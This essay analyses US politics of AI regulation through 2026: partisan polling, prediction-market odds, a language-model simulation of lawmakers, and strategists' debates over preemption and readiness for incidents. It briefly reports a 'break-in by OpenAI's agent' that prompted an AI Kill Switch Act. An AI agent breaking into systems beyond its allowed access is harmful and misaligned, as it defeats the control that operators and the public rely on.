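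This distrust doesn't seem to have weakened Democrats' demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in 2023 data that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. But by early 2026, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can want more regulation because they think the current administration is failing to provide it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between trust in government and general support for AI regulation across their seven countries.

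Some of the apparent division over AI may therefore be disagreement about Trump. People are more likely to judge the president when asked whether the government has done too little than when asked about a particular restriction. But Democrats and Republicans also disagree about AI itself. In the October ABC poll, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans also give more weight to competing with other countries, and Democrats to protecting the environment. A bill would avoid many of these disputes if it covered only testing, security and human control, and left out inequality and emissions.

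Voters can also learn partisan positions from politicians. Trump has defended data centers and opposed strict AI regulation, while several prominent Democrats campaigned against data centers in 2026. If the next president signs an AI safety law after a party-line fight, Republican support could fall well below the 74% who favored a rule for approving models in early 2025. At the time, few voters had heard either party's leaders argue about such a rule.

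## Forecasts and strategists' judgements

Forecasters correctly expected Congress to pass no binding AI law in 2025. This is weak evidence of skill, because simply assuming that Congress would do nothing gave the same answer. Their estimates of the chance that Congress would regulate AI in 2026 ranged from 9% to 35%, partly because the questions defined regulation differently. Strategists disagree about when to push for a law, what to concede in exchange, and whom to persuade. Events in 2026 bear on most of these disagreements.

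### The 2025 forecasts

RAND, a research institute, runs a site where volunteers predict policy events. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance of a federal law with binding AI requirements before 2026. One participant's record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd's forecast was about 4% in May 2025. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 120 people gave a similar law a 5% chance in *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* (2024).

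The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. RAND's crowd, at 1%, scored 0.0001 and the Metaculus crowd, at 5%, scored 0.0025, while a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. But a single outcome can't show whether 1% or 5% was the better estimate. About 73 similar questions would all have to end without a law for the evidence to favor the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1.

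Congress rarely passes AI bills. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models predict policy, counts 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 became law. A forecaster who predicted that none would pass would have been correct for 97.5% of them.

Correctly predicting an event is more impressive than predicting that nothing will happen. State of AI, an annual report on the field, forecast a federal order against state AI laws, and Trump signed one in December 2025.

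People with a stake in a bill can be less reliable forecasters. In March 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, expressed confidence that the parties could agree on AI legislation before the next Congress, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. He was about to help lead the negotiations, so he had good reason to sound hopeful whatever he believed. A few weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described "long odds," and by early December there was no agreement.

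### How wording changes the odds

The forecasts for 2026 came from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. By late July, 820 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Traders bet play money in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* and *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026*. Real-money traders bet in Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, which also appears in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027*, and in a Kalshi market shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*.

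All the deadlines in the table are December 31, 2026, unless it gives another date.

| What would count | Date of the odds | Source | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law regulating AI language models, including some bans on exporting AI software | March 2026 | Solflare | 32% |
| A law overriding state AI rules by January 3, 2027 | March 2026 | Manifold | 24% |
| A law with at least one listed restriction, such as a limit on training or a ban on releasing certain models | Mid-May 2026 | Polymarket | 28% |
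| The same law | June 3, 2026 | ClearMarket | 9% |
| A law or final agency rule on models with hacking or similar abilities like those of Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Manifold | 35% |
| A law or executive order with a safety requirement based on a model's general capabilities | Late July 2026 | Metaculus | 21% |

The two June figures, 9% and 35%, differ partly because the second question also allowed an agency rule, and partly because the government shut down Anthropic's models on June 12, between the two estimates. The 35% may have been too high. An automated trader on Manifold bet against it, estimating 15% to 18% on the grounds that a final rule normally needs a published proposal and a comment period, and that it could find no proposal under way.

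Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* allows a fairer comparison because it covers several rules in a single market with one deadline. In October 2025 its traders gave limits on deepfakes of real people a 43% chance, greater liability for harm caused by AI 23%, and limits on models above a certain size or amount of computing 13%. A forecaster asked whether Congress will regulate AI could therefore reasonably answer 43% or 13%, depending on which rule they had in mind.

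Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on how its terms are defined. In December 2025, "yes" cost one cent in Robinhood's market *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate deepfakes, did not count, but a slightly broader definition would have included it, making "yes" correct.

The June 12 shutdown, the year's most forceful federal action on frontier AI, doesn't count under any of the questions in the table. It wasn't a law, an executive order or a published rule, and Manifold's question about Mythos-class models excludes it by name. Trump's June 2 order doesn't appear to meet Metaculus' test either, because participation is voluntary. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which copies the Metaculus question, counts only a law or order that imposes at least one new requirement on a private developer or user of AI.

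The odds are higher for longer deadlines. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). That is about 12% a year if the chance is the same every year. The 21% that Metaculus showed in July 2026 covered only the rest of that year, which suggests that forecasters had become more optimistic after Mythos. These odds all predate the November election, so they provide little information about the new Congress.

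Even up-to-date odds deserve some caution. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that traders had staked more than $1.4 billion on the midterms. Polymarket's AI safety market had a volume of only about $98,000 in mid-May, and fewer people have a reason to correct a wrong price in a small market. Large markets also make mistakes. They correctly favored Democrats to win the Senate, with odds of at least 70%, but had given 95% to a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who lost her primary. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* reports a watchdog group's finding that underdogs in competitive 2026 primaries won about 30% more often than Kalshi's odds implied. If odds on AI bills had the same bias, a bill given a 9% chance of passing would have about a 12% chance.

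### Expert surveys and simulated politicians

Surveys of specialists could help where markets are small, but the best-known one did not ask what a legislature would adopt. In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT launched, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 107 people who knew the field of AI governance, and it published the results in 2023. Respondents rated 53 possible goals by how they would feel about funding for each.

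Le and colleagues tried to estimate adoption with AI agents instead. In a pilot, a language model played politicians, voters, AI companies, national security agencies and research labs. Each agent judged a policy by the formula

U = α × Re-elect + β × Party + γ × Econ + δ × NatSec + ε × Safety

The terms represent re-election, the party's success, the economy, national security and AI safety, and the Greek letters are their weights. Safety usually does not get the largest weight. Each agent rated the policy from −2 to +2 and reported how much attention AI deserved. An agent playing the government then weighted those views by electoral power and estimated the chance of adoption.

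The table shows the results for a license to train frontier models and for a lighter duty to report large training runs.

| Simulated conditions | License | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 8% | 18% |
| After an attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI driving growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

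In a related test, the researchers took a frontier-license bill that had been vetoed and placed it one week after an imagined catastrophic AI attack. The model's estimate rose to 82%. In another, they took a ban on election deepfakes that had passed and imagined that the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was costly. The model gave the ban only a 30% chance. Its prediction flipped in the expected direction in all five such tests.

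Le and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was reasoning from incentives instead of remembering what had happened. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that real politicians respond to incentives in the same way. The researchers designed the simulation so that its politicians cared mostly about re-election, then described a frightened public, and the simulated politicians acted. This agreement mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. Le and colleagues call the estimates in the table "not empirical predictions."

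A test on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025 is more informative. The model predicted 77% correctly overall, 95% of those with clear incentives and 66% of the harder ones. The descriptions left out identifying details, but the model may still have learned some of the outcomes in training. The scoring was also lenient, because any estimate between 25% and 75% counted as correct if a law was still pending or had only partly passed.

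In the same project, an AI model given only the text of each policy predicted whether it would pass with a balanced accuracy of 80% (the average of its accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed). A rule based only on where the measure was proposed scored 86%. The AI model's score rose to 89% when it was also given the events that led up to each measure. Who decides on a policy, and when, may therefore predict its outcome better than its text does.

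The pilot also multiplies each policy's chance of adoption by a score for its effectiveness. A ban on AI voices in robocalls gets 82% × 0.8, or about 0.66, while a frontier license gets 8% × 0.8, or about 0.06. But the effectiveness score measures only how well each policy would achieve its own aim, not the size of the harm it would prevent, so stopping scam calls counts as much as preventing a catastrophe.

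The researchers will have a better test after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when they score the 68 predictions they have recorded about pending measures. Since most bills in Congress fail, they should compare the results with those of a forecaster who always predicts failure.

### When to push for a law

In January 2026 Anton Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a short window for a major AI law, and then deadlock again once the presidential primary campaign began in late 2027. Before the midterms, Democrats could expect better terms if they waited. Afterward, few members of either party would be content to have done nothing about AI. But once candidates were campaigning on the issue, they would have a reason to block any compromise that settled it.

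In the first part of this prediction, Leicht expected little before the midterms beyond deadlock and lawsuits over Trump's order against state AI laws. This was right about Congress, but the administration created its early-access framework and used export controls to shut down two models. The forecasting questions also did not cover executive actions like these.

It is too early to judge whether the window will open. Democrats won both chambers and want to act on AI, but they have promised investigations as well as laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would "need to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

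Leicht also expected Trump to sign whatever Congress passed, because vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of becoming president. That is plausible for a bill that many Republicans support, but less so for one that Democrats write mostly by themselves.

The election also weakened one of Leicht's reasons for expecting the window to close. He thought majorities were so thin that a few defectors could sink a bill, but House Democrats will have 41 more votes than they need. They could still pass a bill during the primaries, though it would need Republican votes in the Senate. The window will never really have opened if neither chamber has voted on a frontier AI bill by the end of 2027, and the primaries will not have closed it if Congress passes a major one in 2028.

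### Whether to trade preemption for safety rules

Leicht had made a different argument in late 2025, urging safety advocates in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* to accept a federal override of many state AI laws in exchange for strong but narrow rules on frontier models. He expected the advocates' bargaining position to weaken. As AI became more prominent, voters would worry about jobs and children, and groups working on those issues would have little reason to fight for frontier safety. If negotiators had to drop something from a broad AI bill, they would drop the frontier rules first. He also expected Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund that started with $100 million, to scare members of Congress away from safety groups.

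Prominent safety groups rejected a draft resembling this trade that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the groups believed the terms would keep improving. They also depended on allies, such as unions and child safety organizations, who would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

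So far, the groups' decision to wait looks like the better one. The proposed override of state laws narrowed between June and July, and by November Trahan wanted a floor. Industry is also losing in the states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the trade group CCIA had asked him in May to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the better federal terms aren't law yet, and the groups will have been wrong to wait if Congress passes a ceiling with weaker safety rules than the June draft, or passes nothing before a disaster that those rules might have prevented. They probably lost little by refusing, since Leicht thought the June draft would almost certainly have failed anyway.

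Some evidence supports his claim that public concern mostly helps other issues. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to advance a bill on permits for energy and infrastructure projects that would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers. No frontier safety bill has reached a floor vote in either chamber. But frontier safety has become more prominent than he expected in 2025, when he saw no obvious way for that to happen. By mid-2026 he was predicting that AI safety would become a mainstream concern.

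The terms of the trade may also need to change. Leicht wanted Congress to override state laws on more subjects than the new safety rules covered. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That would give industry much less relief from state laws than Leicht's deal, but state officials might be more willing to accept it.

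### Public pressure, and sponsors from both parties

Some campaigners think this kind of bargaining can only produce rules too weak to matter. Groups such as PauseAI want to build enough public pressure to stop the development of more powerful AI. They think politicians will defy a rich industry only if they fear voters more.

The 2026 elections gave advocates of a mass movement some encouragement. Opponents of data centers beat a much better-funded industry in nearly every local vote. Crowell & Moring report that Michigan voters elected to Congress William Lawrence, a Democrat who built his campaign on opposing local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. But people can oppose a data center without wanting to ban superintelligence, and polls show more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. The case for a mass movement would be stronger if an incumbent lost a seat over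 frontier AI or a congressional committee approved a pause. If several more elections pass without either, the skeptics are probably right.

Leicht argued in 2025 that neither a movement nor a series of frightening incidents would be enough to produce good frontier policy. He is also skeptical of spending heavily on a few candidates. In *The Flood*, he argues that a large, visible campaign attracts opposing money, and recommends funding many separate groups that can each speak to a different part of the electorate. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, political funds on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law. Bores lost to the early favorite, Micah Lasher, as Leicht had predicted in January, but one race with a strong favorite is little evidence for or against Leicht's view. The 2028 primaries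 will be a better test, because they will show whether candidates from several political camps adopt safety policies or avoid AI for fear of the spending it attracts.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, wants the AI safety field to move resources from research to advocacy. He also thinks advocates should insist that any bill they endorse has sponsors from both parties. He considers Biden's executive order a mistake because only one party backed it, it did little to reduce catastrophic risk, and it made further policies harder to pass. Defenders of the order reply that Congress wasn't going to act soon, and that having to report bad test results gives a company a reason to fix the problems.

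Biden's association with AI safety did not turn Republicans against it for good, though people in this debate disagreed in 2025 about whether it had. Republicans have since co-sponsored bills on whistleblowers, shutdown powers and outside audits, and Trump's administration has gone further than Biden's in restricting individual models. But none of those bills has reached a floor vote, even with sponsors from both parties. Green-Lowe's rule also fits less well in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the governorship and legislature, so frontier AI bills didn't need Republican sponsors to pass. In Congress, his rule would look wrong if a bill introduced with sponsors from only one party became law and survived a change of president.

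### Preparing for an incident

Green-Lowe's group urged Congress to pass its legislation immediately, but didn't expect that to work. Its main strategy was to have bills ready for a crisis. This is appealing because drafting a good AI law takes months, and politicians may then demand one within days.

The simulation's numbers show how much could depend on an incident, although they are too weak to use as forecasts. Suppose a frontier license has an 8% chance of passing in normal times and an 82% chance after a catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The license's overall chance is

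90% × 8% + 10% × 82% = 15.4%.

More than half of that (8.2 points) comes from the case where the catastrophe has already happened, when a license could at most prevent a second one. For anyone who thinks the first catastrophe could be impossible to recover from, this is a serious objection to waiting for one, though not to having a bill ready.

The incidents of 2026 were a partial test because they frightened officials without causing mass deaths. In Congress, Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act within days of the break-in by OpenAI's agent, but the bill was still in committee more than four months later. The executive branch acted much faster against Anthropic's models because it could use existing export control powers.

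The simulated attack made politicians indifferent to how burdensome a policy was, so a license became as likely as a reporting duty. The real incidents didn't have that effect either. After Mythos, industry and some people in the White House objected to mandatory approvals, and the idea ended as a voluntary order. A worse incident might overcome such objections. The strategy of waiting with a finished draft would have failed if an incident killed many people and Congress still passed nothing within a year, or ignored the prepared bills and hastily wrote something else.
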